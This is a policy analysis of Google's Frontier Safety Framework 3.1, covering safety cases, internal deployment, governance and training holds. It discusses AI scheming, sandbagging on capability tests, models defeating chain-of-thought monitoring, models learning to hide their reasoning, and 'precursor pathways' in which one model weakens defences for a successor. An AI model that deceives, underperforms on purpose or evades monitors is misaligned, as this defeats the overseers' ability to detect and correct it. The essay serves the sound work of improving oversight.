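Google gives no formula for residual risk. It lists factors it may consider, including how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse or misalignment is, how widely it will deploy the model and whether similar models have misbehaved before. To take invented numbers, if agents complete a million research tasks a year and attempt something harmful in one of every 100,000, they make ten harmful attempts a year. If an automated monitor catches 95% of these and human reviewers catch 80% of the rest, one attempt succeeds every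 ten years on average. But the attempts that get past the monitor may also be harder for people to catch. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, one succeeds every two and a half years.

The rate of attempts is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, Google would need to see about 300,000 tasks in a row without an attempt. Agents could run that many tests, but the result would be useful only if the model behaved the same way in real work as in the tests.

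A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such an estimate. Google defines it as an "assessable argument" that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. It consists of claims, evidence and the steps that connect them, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

In version 3.0, the whole assessment took the form of a safety case, and the governance body had to find the case adequate. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements the assessment, and the body has to find the residual risk acceptable. The change could matter when a safety case has a gap but the reviewers still believe the risk is low, because they can now more easily approve the deployment, where the old wording would have given them good grounds to send the case back.

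When assessing misuse risks, Google may count it in a model's favour that other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Its list of factors for the research levels rightly omits this, because a competitor's weaker safeguards don't make it safer to let a Google model work on Google's training code. But the list only gives examples, so Google hasn't ruled the argument out.

### Why the rule covers Google's own staff

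Harm through misuse requires someone who wants to misuse the model. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff because they make it less likely that such a person works for the company or has access to the model. At the research levels, harm can occur without bad intentions. An honest researcher might ask a model to improve the training code, as the company wants, and harm could still come from a flaw in the model's aims or from the pace of progress itself. A background check on the researcher would not help with either risk.

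Google's handling of Argon illustrates the contrast. Koray Kavukcuoglu said that Google's internal teams and trusted defenders outside the company would get the model without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Google made this decision when it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL for cyber attacks. The decision is consistent with the framework. It is also reasonable, because people who defend networks need a model that will discuss attacks.

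But the distinction between misuse and misalignment leaves out the fact that cyber skill is also useful to a model pursuing its own aims inside the company. Removing the guardrails makes a model comply with more of its users' requests, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model more likely to act on its own. Still, an assessment of internal use should consider a model's cyber skills together with its ability to avoid oversight, which the rules for the misuse domains don't require.

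### From "large-scale" to "high-risk"

In version 3.0, Google extended its safety case reviews to internal use, but only for "large scale internal deployments", and it did not say what made a deployment large. Version 3.1 instead covers "high-risk internal deployments", which Google defines as releases to employees for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Google gives two examples of such uses, automating machine learning research and building internal security infrastructure.

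| Internal use | Large-scale (version 3.0)? | High-risk (version 3.1)? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers run thousands of agents on AI experiments | No by number of users, yes by number of agents | Yes, because the agents are automating AI research |
| 50,000 staff use a coding assistant | Yes | Not for most of them, but yes for some who work on AI training or security |
| A model generates training data for its successor | No by number of users, yes by volume of output | Probably, if Google regards it as a deployment at all |

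The first case, in which twenty people use thousands of agents, is the best argument for the new phrase. That group could change the direction of a laboratory's research, but under version 3.0 Google could have called the deployment small because of its number of users.

The coding assistant is harder to classify because the definition applies to uses, and 50,000 people will use the same tool for different things. Most of them might be fixing web pages while a few hundred change the code that trains the next model. Google could give those few hundred a separately approved version or treat the whole deployment as high-risk. If it did neither, high-risk use could begin inside a deployment classed as ordinary, without anyone deciding to start it.

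Generating training data could fall outside both phrases. Google defines internal deployment as a release to employees for internal use, but a model that writes millions of practice problems for its successor may be used by only a handful of engineers. Google could also describe the work as developing the successor rather than deploying the present model, so the condition on deployment mitigations would not apply. Generating training data ought to count as high-risk because it is one of the most direct ways for one model to influence another.

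Some real uses are just as hard to classify. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon agents are helping to rewrite large programs, including more than 800,000 lines for the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system. The new code is in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A kernel controls everything else that runs on a device, so a flaw in it could be serious, but the kernel isn't clearly "internal security infrastructure". Google puts these rewrites through automated and manual audits, tests in emulation and further checks before it uses them, which is sensible however the work is classified.

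The new phrase is better overall, but scale still matters because small risks add up. If 50,000 people each give an assistant 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, it does 250 million tasks a year. A one in 100 million chance of a serious incident per task would mean two or three incidents a year. Google mentions a deployment's scope as a factor in the residual risk assessment, but under version 3.1 scale alone no longer triggers that assessment. A rule that covered internal use if it was either large-scale or high-risk would be safer, and an outsider could check whether use was large-scale by counting users and tasks.

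### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

Google has not announced that a model has reached a research level, so it has had no reason to publish a safety case for one. In the nearest public example, published in May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to scheme, which means to covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend.

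The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If a model needs stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and this model lacked those abilities, then it could not have caused such harm. The DeepMind team based the first premise on earlier literature, its own threat analysis and an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second premise, the team tested the model on tasks that stood in for the two abilities, and it did not reliably show either. Gemini 3 Pro's scores for both were still low six months later.

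This is an inability argument, so it does not depend on the model's aims, which is a great advantage because nobody knows how to prove that those aims are good. The argument also has some redundancy, since it holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. If there is a 10% chance that the tests missed stealth and a 10% chance that they missed situational awareness, and the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that deliberately performed badly would do so on both sets of tests. If there is a 5% chance of that, and it accounts for half of each 10%, the chance of both errors rises to about 5%.

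### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from safety-critical engineering to this argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for stating its claims clearly, publishing its tests and admitting some of the argument's weaknesses, but found important gaps.

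The reviewers found the scope unclear in several ways. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Gmail. This matters because a model that can change the code behind those services has far more ways to cause severe harm than one that helps a few researchers.

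The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth, citing two accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a mistaken code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

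The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and nobody was trying to cause damage in either incident. But the CrowdStrike example still makes the premise doubtful. If an honest mistake can get through, so could a deliberate change that looks like one, and disguising a change as a mistake probably requires less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The example is also relevant to which uses Google should call high-risk, because the ability to push a change to millions of machines may matter more than whether the task is AI research.

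The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. The safety case needs the broader claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use, and the reviewers found only weak support for that. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and the tests covered a limited range of behaviour.

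Another criticism is that the argument may not stay valid for long. DeepMind expected it to hold into the near future, but situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning and understanding what others believe, also make a model more useful. Developers are therefore working to add abilities that would undermine the safety case. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

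The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google had used it for one or had intended it only as research. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to DeepMind. If the case was only research, many of the gaps do little harm. But a safety case under version 3.1 has to support a deployment decision, so the reviewers' standard is the right one for the next case.

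The next safety case will also need a different argument. A model that can do the work of a research team will almost certainly understand a good deal about its own situation, so Google could hardly argue that it lacks the ability to cause harm. Google would have to show that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to get around them, or that the model is very unlikely to try. Version 3.1 suggests both kinds of evidence for the research levels. Both are harder to produce than a low test score, and the second raises again the problem of proving what goals a model has.

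### When the review comes after the use

At the acceleration level, the requirement has a problem of order, which follows from four premises:

1. A model reaches the acceleration level only after its use has substantially sped up AI progress.
2. Google requires a safety case before high-risk internal use only if the model has reached a research level.
3. A model speeds up Google's AI progress mainly through its use in AI research at Google.
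4. That use is high-risk internal use.

Together these imply that high-risk use comes before the model reaches the level, while a safety case is required only afterwards. The review would therefore follow the use it is supposed to precede.

The first two premises come from the text of the framework. The third is an assumption, since customers' research could also speed up the field, but it fits Google's plan to judge the level partly by its own progress. The fourth is the easiest to deny, because a model that saves each of several thousand researchers an hour a day might speed up progress considerably without automating anyone's research, and Google might not call that use high-risk. But denying it doesn't help much, because a model could then reach a critical level through use that Google had never considered risky enough to review.

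The delay could be long. In the earlier example, Google needed about ten monthly readings for an even chance of noticing that its pace of progress had doubled. If it then took two months to write and review a safety case, its researchers would have used the model for a year without one, and might already have moved on to its successor.

Google also doesn't say what happens if a model reaches the level while researchers are already using it. High-risk internal deployments "take place only after" the governance body has accepted the risk, which suggests that researchers should stop using the model until then. A less strict reading is that the deployment has already taken place and may continue while Google writes the case. Google would be much more tempted by this second reading, because the model would by definition have become important to its research and stopping would disrupt that work.

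The automation level avoids this logical problem because it depends only on what a model can do. In practice, high-risk use could still begin before the safety case is made, since staff may have been running research agents for weeks before the full assessment.

### Three possible replies

Google does not require the response plan to include a safety case, so a model that has passed the alert threshold but is still below the acceleration CCL can go into high-risk internal use without one. Google could add this requirement to the plan. Models reach the alert threshold before that CCL, and an alert can be based on tests of research skill before progress speeds up. The requirement would therefore solve the problem if Google ran the tests before research use began.

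A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its deployment well enough, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Because this definition depends on ability, a model can reach the level before anyone has used it. At this level, Google has to find the residual risk acceptable before high-risk internal use, and it repeats the assessment periodically. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought during high-risk work.

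This improves on version 3.0, which had almost the same definition, but only as an illustration with no criteria for accepting the risk. Google now has a duty that can apply well before a model reaches the acceleration level, and it covers the danger that seems most urgent in internal use, a model that acts against the people it works for.

The tracked level only partly fills the gap. Google does not require a safety case for it, and may accept the risk if it finds that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, which is difficult to establish. A model that doubled the pace of research but did nothing without its users' knowledge would never reach the tracked level, even though AI could then advance too quickly for testing and regulation to keep up.

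Version 3.0 also had a higher level for models that might undermine human control undetected even while Google monitored their outputs. Version 3.1 has no equivalent. Google may soon need one, because thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when motivated to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance is reassuring for now, since a hidden plan would probably need the most reasoning in the hardest research, but the drop may shrink as models improve.

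The safety case requirement could still protect against the next model. Once Google knows that one model has accelerated its research, it can write a safety case for the successor before anyone uses it. This works if the successor is treated as having reached the same capability level, which is the sensible reading of the requirement but not the literal one. Google would then have used only one generation of models without a prior safety case.

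However, that generation could do lasting damage. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which a model weakens a company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it so heavily that they stop checking its work. If the first model had helped build the monitoring or tests, its successor's safety case would rest partly on evidence that an unreviewed model had produced.

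The replies address much of the problem, especially the tracked level, but they don't cover the first model that greatly speeds up research without being stealthy enough to reach that level. Google could close this gap by extending its rule for small external releases to internal research. It would then assume that a new frontier model has reached the acceleration level, and write the safety case before giving researchers the model. If that is too much work for every model, Google could limit the rule to models that have passed an alert threshold.

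### Argon inside Google

Thousands of Google's staff were already using Argon when the company announced it on 30 September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). Business Today adds that they used it for coding, research and writing. Google's public account of the model's safety came about two weeks later, on 13 October, when Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The long safety report dates from the same month.

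This order of events doesn't show that Google broke its own rules. Google did not find that Argon had reached a research level, so the rules did not require a safety case for using the model in research, and the misuse thresholds do not restrict internal use in this way. It is less clear whether Google followed its rules on the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google said that it could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" this level, but the duty to assess residual risk begins when a model has reached it. A cautious company would treat approaching the level the same as reaching it, because a model that might be close to the level might also have passed it.

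Google appears to have been cautious in this respect. Google DeepMind's safety report includes about eleven pages on the overall assessment of loss-of-control risks and its key assumptions, followed by an assessment of the model's alignment. Google also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions, has a team to respond to alerts and can stop a task in progress. It avoids training the model against these monitors because the model could then learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

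The October report doesn't show whether Google finished the assessment before thousands of people had access to the model or only before customers did. The publication date doesn't settle this, because a company can complete an internal review months before publishing a report. Google could settle it by publishing three dates: when researchers first gave the model high-risk work, when Google completed the residual risk assessment, and when the governance body accepted the result. Publishing these dates wouldn't reveal anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

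Dates matter even more for a model that stays inside the company. In May 2026, Google said it was using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and planned to release it in June. It didn't, and in July it said only that it was still testing the model, as Mynavi News recounts. Each time a model's release is delayed, the deadline for its full capability assessment is delayed too, while employees can keep using the model.

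Anthropic carries out a 24-hour review focused on alignment before it extends agentic use of a model more widely within the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute also reports that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic found with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, so reviewing only the version meant for customers would have come too late for most of them. A day is far too short for a full safety case, given that Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing one. But it is long enough to catch obvious problems, and Google could use a similar review to decide whether researchers may start work while it prepares the full safety case.

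## Who approves and who is told

Under version 3.1, high-risk internal use of a research-level model may begin only after the "appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. Google does not define this term in the glossary, and it could mean a committee, a department or a single senior manager.

### Which decisions reach a governance body

The table compares the decisions that Google assigned to governance bodies in version 2.0 with those in version 3.1.

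| Decision | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the response plan after an alert | Governance bodies "such as" three councils | No approver named |
| Accepting the risk of an external release | The "appropriate corporate governance body", for general release only | The "appropriate governance function", for any external deployment |
| Accepting the risk of high-risk internal use | No rule | The same function |
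| Letting a low-risk external release skip the full capability assessment | No rule | The same function |
| Reviewing material updates to a safety case | No reviewer named | The same function |
| Reviewing the framework | The AGI Safety Council, "periodically" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", at least once a year |

Google added several decisions in version 3.1, and the one on internal use matters most for AI research. But it also removed version 2.0's requirement that governance bodies review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Internal procedures may still require this, but the published rules would now let the team that ran the tests write the plan, approve it and raise the alert threshold as part of it. This is a serious omission because Google makes the response plan while it still has time to prepare.

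Google does not say who decides that a model has reached a research level, that a use counts as high-risk, or that security below the recommended level is adequate. These decisions determine whether a governance body hears about a model at all, so a use wrongly classed as ordinary never reaches that body.

The yearly review could catch mistakes of this kind. In it, Google assesses whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it, and lists a "record of adherence to the framework" as a possible source. Google also holds the review early if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's suitability or the company's adherence to it has been materially undermined. But a year is a long time between reviews at Google's current pace, since the company released eight models, four Flash and four Gemini 4, in the seven and a half months after it published version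 3.1.

### From three councils to an unnamed function

The three councils in version 2.0 were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for checking how Google implemented the framework. *Responsibility & Safety*, a page about Google DeepMind's approach, describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal group that evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. The page lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as its co-chairs. Google did not explain in version 2.0 what the Trust & Compliance Council does, but the name suggests that it covers the whole company.

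Even then, Google had not committed to having a particular body approve plans. It introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so one council could approve a plan alone, or another body could. A general term also stays accurate when a company reorganises, as Google did four months after publishing version 3.1.

The names were still useful. An outsider who knew that the Responsibility and Safety Council had approved a plan could find out who chaired the council and ask whether those people were also responsible for a launch, which isn't possible when the approving function is unnamed.

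In version 3.1, Google describes its internal governance in three sentences. It says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Escalation procedures determine who takes over a decision that is too serious for the people handling it, or that they disagree about.

Whether work can start during the disagreement matters as much as who settles it. Suppose a safety reviewer thinks the monitoring of a group of research agents is too weak, but the head of the project wants to start on Monday. If the agents must wait for a senior person to decide, the project head has a reason to fix the monitoring quickly, but if they can start in the meantime, the project head benefits from a longer dispute. Google doesn't say whether the agents must wait, or whether a reviewer who loses the argument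 can appeal to someone more senior.

### What counts as acceptable

The governance function must decide whether the residual risk is "acceptable". For deployment mitigations, this means the added likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment "has been reduced to an acceptable level", which repeats the word without defining it. According to the glossary, the capability levels determine what is acceptable, but they describe what a model can do and don't specify how much risk may remain.

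The closest thing to a rule is proportionality. Google wants the burden of a mitigation to match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". An example with invented figures shows how this differs from a fixed limit. Suppose a severe incident would cost the world $1 trillion, and a model's current safeguards leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Another safeguard would halve the chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm, but would slow Google's research at a cost of $150 million.

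A body that weighs costs against benefits would reject the safeguard and accept the risk, while one with a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would have to refuse the deployment until the risk was ten times lower, regardless of the cost.

The answer also depends heavily on the estimated chance of an incident, and two competent reviewers could easily differ by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the same safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm and is well worth its price. Google would bear most of the cost of slower research, while the public would bear most of the harm from an incident.

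Another difficulty is that Google judges each deployment separately and does not require anyone to add up the risks. Eight deployments that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm might each look acceptable, but together they add a chance of about 1 in 1,250.

Google could set a rough upper limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and below it judge whether the risk is proportionate to the benefits. There are good reasons not to set a precise numerical limit. Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing, and staff could be tempted to produce whatever estimate satisfied the limit. The governance function could also record its estimate of the risk before each decision. Google could then compare those estimates with later incidents to see whether they tended to be too low.

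### The risk assessors' move to global affairs

In August 2026 Google announced internally that it would move about 90 people who assess the risks of its models from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the move after seeing the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

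The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users. Press accounts do not list tests of AI research ability among its tasks, so its move may affect the two research levels only indirectly. The clearest link is Helen King, who leads the team and co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates the laboratory's projects. If she moved with the team, she now works outside the laboratory.

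Staff feared that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that some asked to transfer to teams that were staying in DeepMind and that Google refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that King told staff the team would keep its remit, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that publishing research externally would remain important.

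Google used the opposite reasoning in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These may not be the same people, and Google moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group around that time. Still, if being close to the models was a benefit in 2024, losing that closeness in 2026 is a drawback.

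One argument for the move is that evaluators inside a laboratory may report to the managers whose launch they could delay. Those managers were under pressure that summer. *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* described a company months behind schedule with its most powerful model and a new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had to show results quickly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and long-time chief executive, had stepped back to become its chairman. He wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders.

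A separate reporting line could protect evaluators from that pressure, but global affairs is an odd place to put them. Its job is to represent Google to governments, and a finding that a model is dangerous makes that job harder. The evaluators would therefore trade one conflict of interest for another, and would probably lose some access. Losing access would be worse for evaluations of AI research capabilities, because the best evidence is in the laboratory's daily work. King made the right promises, and Google could show that it has kept them by reporting how long evaluators waited for new checkpoints before and after the move.

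### When Google tells governments

If a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and commercial considerations. Google sets no deadline and does not say who decides. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework had almost the same wording.

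"Unmitigated" narrows this aim a great deal, as four situations show.

| Situation | Would Google aim to inform a government? |
|---|---|
| A model has passed an alert threshold but not reached the CCL | No |
| A model has reached a CCL and the governance function has accepted the risk | Probably not, since Google would consider the risk mitigated |
| A model has reached a CCL and the governance function has refused its deployment | Unclear, since Google might count keeping the model unused as mitigation |
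| Google finds that a model already in daily use has reached the acceleration level | Yes, if it considers the risk material and its existing safeguards inadequate |

In the second situation, a government would learn nothing under this provision just when a second opinion would be most useful. If Google had wrongly judged its safeguards adequate, it would also wrongly conclude that it had nothing to disclose.

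Google could at least send a short notice that a model had reached a research level, giving the date and the decision, and keep the details confidential. The law may require Google to report more than it aims to report under the framework.

### What would show that a body can refuse

Google could follow every step described here and still have a governance function that approves everything it receives. A written charter would be the easiest evidence that it doesn't. The charter would name the members, give them the power to block a deployment, and specify who can overrule them and whether that person must record the reasons.

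A charter shows only what the approving body may do, so an investigator would also want to see its decisions. The best evidence would be the records of a request that the body sent back: the request itself, the objection, the safeguard that Google then added, and access logs showing that researchers could not use the model for that purpose until the body approved it. Outright refusals are likely to be rare in any company, because staff learn what the body will reject and fix it before they apply.

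For the same reason, a run of approvals is weak evidence that a body approves requests without scrutiny. If it had an independent 10% chance of refusing each request, it would still approve ten in a row 35% of the time. The chance of thirty approvals in a row is about 4%, so suspicion would be more reasonable then. There may be no decisions to count at the research levels, because Google has not announced that any model has reached one.

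Neither Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro nor its restricted first release of Argon shows a governance body stopping managers who wanted to go ahead. The delay, in the summer of 2026, could have come from a refusal to approve the model on safety grounds, but also from disappointing performance or a shortage of chips. Google did restrict Argon, so somebody there could limit a launch, but that person may have been the manager in charge of it.

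An employee can object to a decision without having the formal power to refuse it. According to thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Alex Turner, who resigned, said he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose. That dispute was about a government customer, not the framework's capability levels, but it illustrates why a reviewer needs an agreed right to block a decision, since arguing against it may achieve nothing.

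### Auditors and the White House accord

Google could let an outsider inspect the record without making it public. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

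A board committee would sit above the executives who want a model released, so a safety reviewer could take a dispute to it. An auditor could check that someone who had seen the safety case approved the deployment before it happened. But auditors usually test whether a company followed its own rules. If the rule is that the risk must be "acceptable", an auditor can confirm that somebody accepted the risk but would have no basis for saying that the decision was wrong.

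Hassabis had proposed a stronger outside check in July, a standards body within the US government for companies at the frontier. Companies would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it could later coordinate a slowdown if necessary. thezvi considered the plan much better than nothing but far from sufficient. Two critics he quotes, Eli Tyre and Aaron Scher, pointed out that the plan did not seem to cover models that a company uses only internally.

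## Whether the framework can delay a training run

The slowdown that Hassabis suggested would need other companies and a government to take part. Google's own rules could delay training without that cooperation, but only if they required engineers to stop a run when a safeguard was missing. For a model at a research level, version 3.1 contains one condition that could have this effect, which concerns the security of the model's weights. Google can satisfy it by judging that its existing security is adequate. The rest of the procedure restricts the release or use of models that already exist.

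### The obligations one by one

The table lists what Google requires in version 3.1, roughly in the order in which the steps would apply to a new model.

| Obligation | What it can hold up | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Do a full capability assessment of a new frontier model | Its first external release | Small, low-risk releases that a governance function accepts |
| Check later versions for material gains | The external release of a version that needs another full assessment | Gains that don't undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk |
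| Draw up and apply a response plan after an alert | Nothing specified | If the risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold |
| At a research level, reduce the risk through deployment mitigations, write a safety case and get approval | External release and high-risk internal use | Further development, and internal use that isn't high-risk |
| At a research level, secure the weights | Further development and deployment | Google may judge security below the recommended level adequate |
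| At the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, reduce the risk through deployment mitigations | External release and high-risk internal use | Further development, and models that are very unlikely to have harmful tendencies |
| At the same tracked level, secure the weights | Further development and deployment | Google recommends no particular level and decides what is adequate |

Google includes the words "not further development" in the condition on deployment mitigations but omits them from the next condition, on security. The omission looks deliberate. Google explains in a footnote that deployment mitigations vary with the kind of deployment that could cause severe harm, whereas protecting the weights helps against every kind of risk. Weights are also worth stealing during training, so it makes sense for the security condition to cover development.

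The condition is still weaker than the rule for deployment. Google says external and high-risk internal deployments "take place only after" a governance function has accepted the risk. It doesn't say the same about training. Instead, it says it will treat a model at a research level as acceptable for further development or deployment "if" the conditions hold.

Version 3.1 should be read as allowing work to continue only if the condition is met, although "if" doesn't strictly exclude other grounds for carrying on. Similarly, a swimming pool's rule that children may swim if an adult is present is understood to mean that they may not swim alone. Google also made the condition firmer by changing "if, for example" in version 3.0 to "if" in version 3.1. It still doesn't say what should happen to a run when the condition fails. Engineers might have to stop at once or after the current stage, or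 they might be free to continue while colleagues improve the security.

### What the security condition would catch

The condition applies to a model that has reached a research level. A new pretraining run starts from random weights, which have no abilities, so Google could begin training a successor while the current model's security fell short. The condition would apply to the successor only once Google found that it had also reached the level.

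That finding could come late, because Google sets no date for a full assessment during training. If a model reached the automation level on day 50 of a 90-day run, and Google did its full assessment a month after the run ended, the run would have finished without interruption. The weights would have needed level 4 protection for 70 days before anyone established this.

The condition can hardly affect the run that produced a model at the acceleration level. A model reaches that level only after people have used it to speed up AI progress, so its main training is long over. Google could still have to hold back updates to the model, such as another round of reinforcement learning.

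The condition could stop a training run if engineers tested a checkpoint partway through and found it at the automation level. If Google's security were at level 3 and moving to level 4 took a year, the condition, read literally, would stop further training on that model for a year. Few managers would accept this if they had an alternative, and Google has given them one by allowing itself to judge its existing security adequate on grounds such as what other developers do for similar models.

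A milder remedy might have more effect in practice. Google could require a short pause in training after such a finding. During the pause, it would reduce the number of people with access, move old checkpoints to better storage and decide what else to do before training resumed. A safety reviewer would be more likely to persuade a manager to accept a pause of two weeks than one of a year.

### How the hold on development disappeared

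In version 1.0 of the framework, released in 2024, Google said it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model reached the alert thresholds in its early warning tests before suitable mitigations were ready. One purpose was to ensure that "models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations".

This aim went further than anything in version 3.1. Models usually reach a capability level through training, so a company that wants its security ready first must be willing to stop or postpone training. Google would also have faced that decision at a useful time, after a warning and before the dangerous model existed.

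However, the words "or implement additional protocols" gave Google a way to avoid a hold. Google's example was a more precise early warning evaluation. Better tests might show that the model was further from the level than it had seemed, and then it would be reasonable to continue. But Google could also run better tests instead of adding the missing security.

Google weakened the wording in version 2.0. After an alert, if existing mitigations might not be enough, Google's plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development until better ones were in place. Google dropped the aim of keeping models from reaching a CCL without suitable security, but the new wording did specify when a pause should end.

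| Version | Wording on a hold | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Google "would" hold deployment or development, or add other protocols | A model passes the early warning tests before mitigations are ready |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve" a hold | A model triggers an alert, and available mitigations may not be sufficient |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | None; deployment mitigations are "not" a condition for further development | Does not apply |
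| 3.1 (April 2026) | None; the same exemption | Does not apply |

There is no public sign that Google used the hold while the framework included it. Version 1.0 may never have been fully in use. Under version 2.0, Google responded to Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert with more testing and faster work on mitigations, which seems proportionate for a model below the critical level.

In version 3.0, Google removed the optional hold on development and began to require a safety case before large-scale internal use of research-level models. I think this was a good exchange, because a company can pause its own training without a document that permits it, but Google could have kept the hold as well. A safety reviewer who wants to stop a run can no longer cite a published sentence that lists a hold among the expected responses, and now has to argue against one that exempts further development from the deployment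 condition.

### Slowing the next model by withholding the last one

Even if Google never stops a training run directly, it can slow the next one by keeping its current model out of its AI research. Until Google accepts the risk of using that model for AI research, the people building its successor have to work without it.

As an invented example, suppose N makes half of the research work five times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that used to take ten months now takes six, with five for the unchanged half and one for the faster half. Research therefore runs at 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 times its former speed.

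Suppose that Google bars its researchers from using N for two months while it completes the safety case. The work they do in that time would have taken 2 ÷ 1.67 = 1.2 months with N's help, so the ban delays their research by 0.8 months, or about three and a half weeks.

In general, a ban of T months sets progress back by T × (1 − 1/s) months of assisted work, where s is the overall speedup from the model.

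| Overall speedup from model N | Assisted work lost in a two-month ban |
|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.3 months |
| 1.67x | 0.8 months |
| 2x | 1.0 month |
| 5x | 1.6 months |
| 20x | 1.9 months |

The time lost can never exceed the length of the ban, and it comes close only if the model would do nearly all the research. This pattern is convenient for safety because the ban causes a long delay only when the model could transform research. For the same reason, the pressure to finish the safety case quickly, or to decide that a use isn't high-risk, would be greatest for the most capable models.

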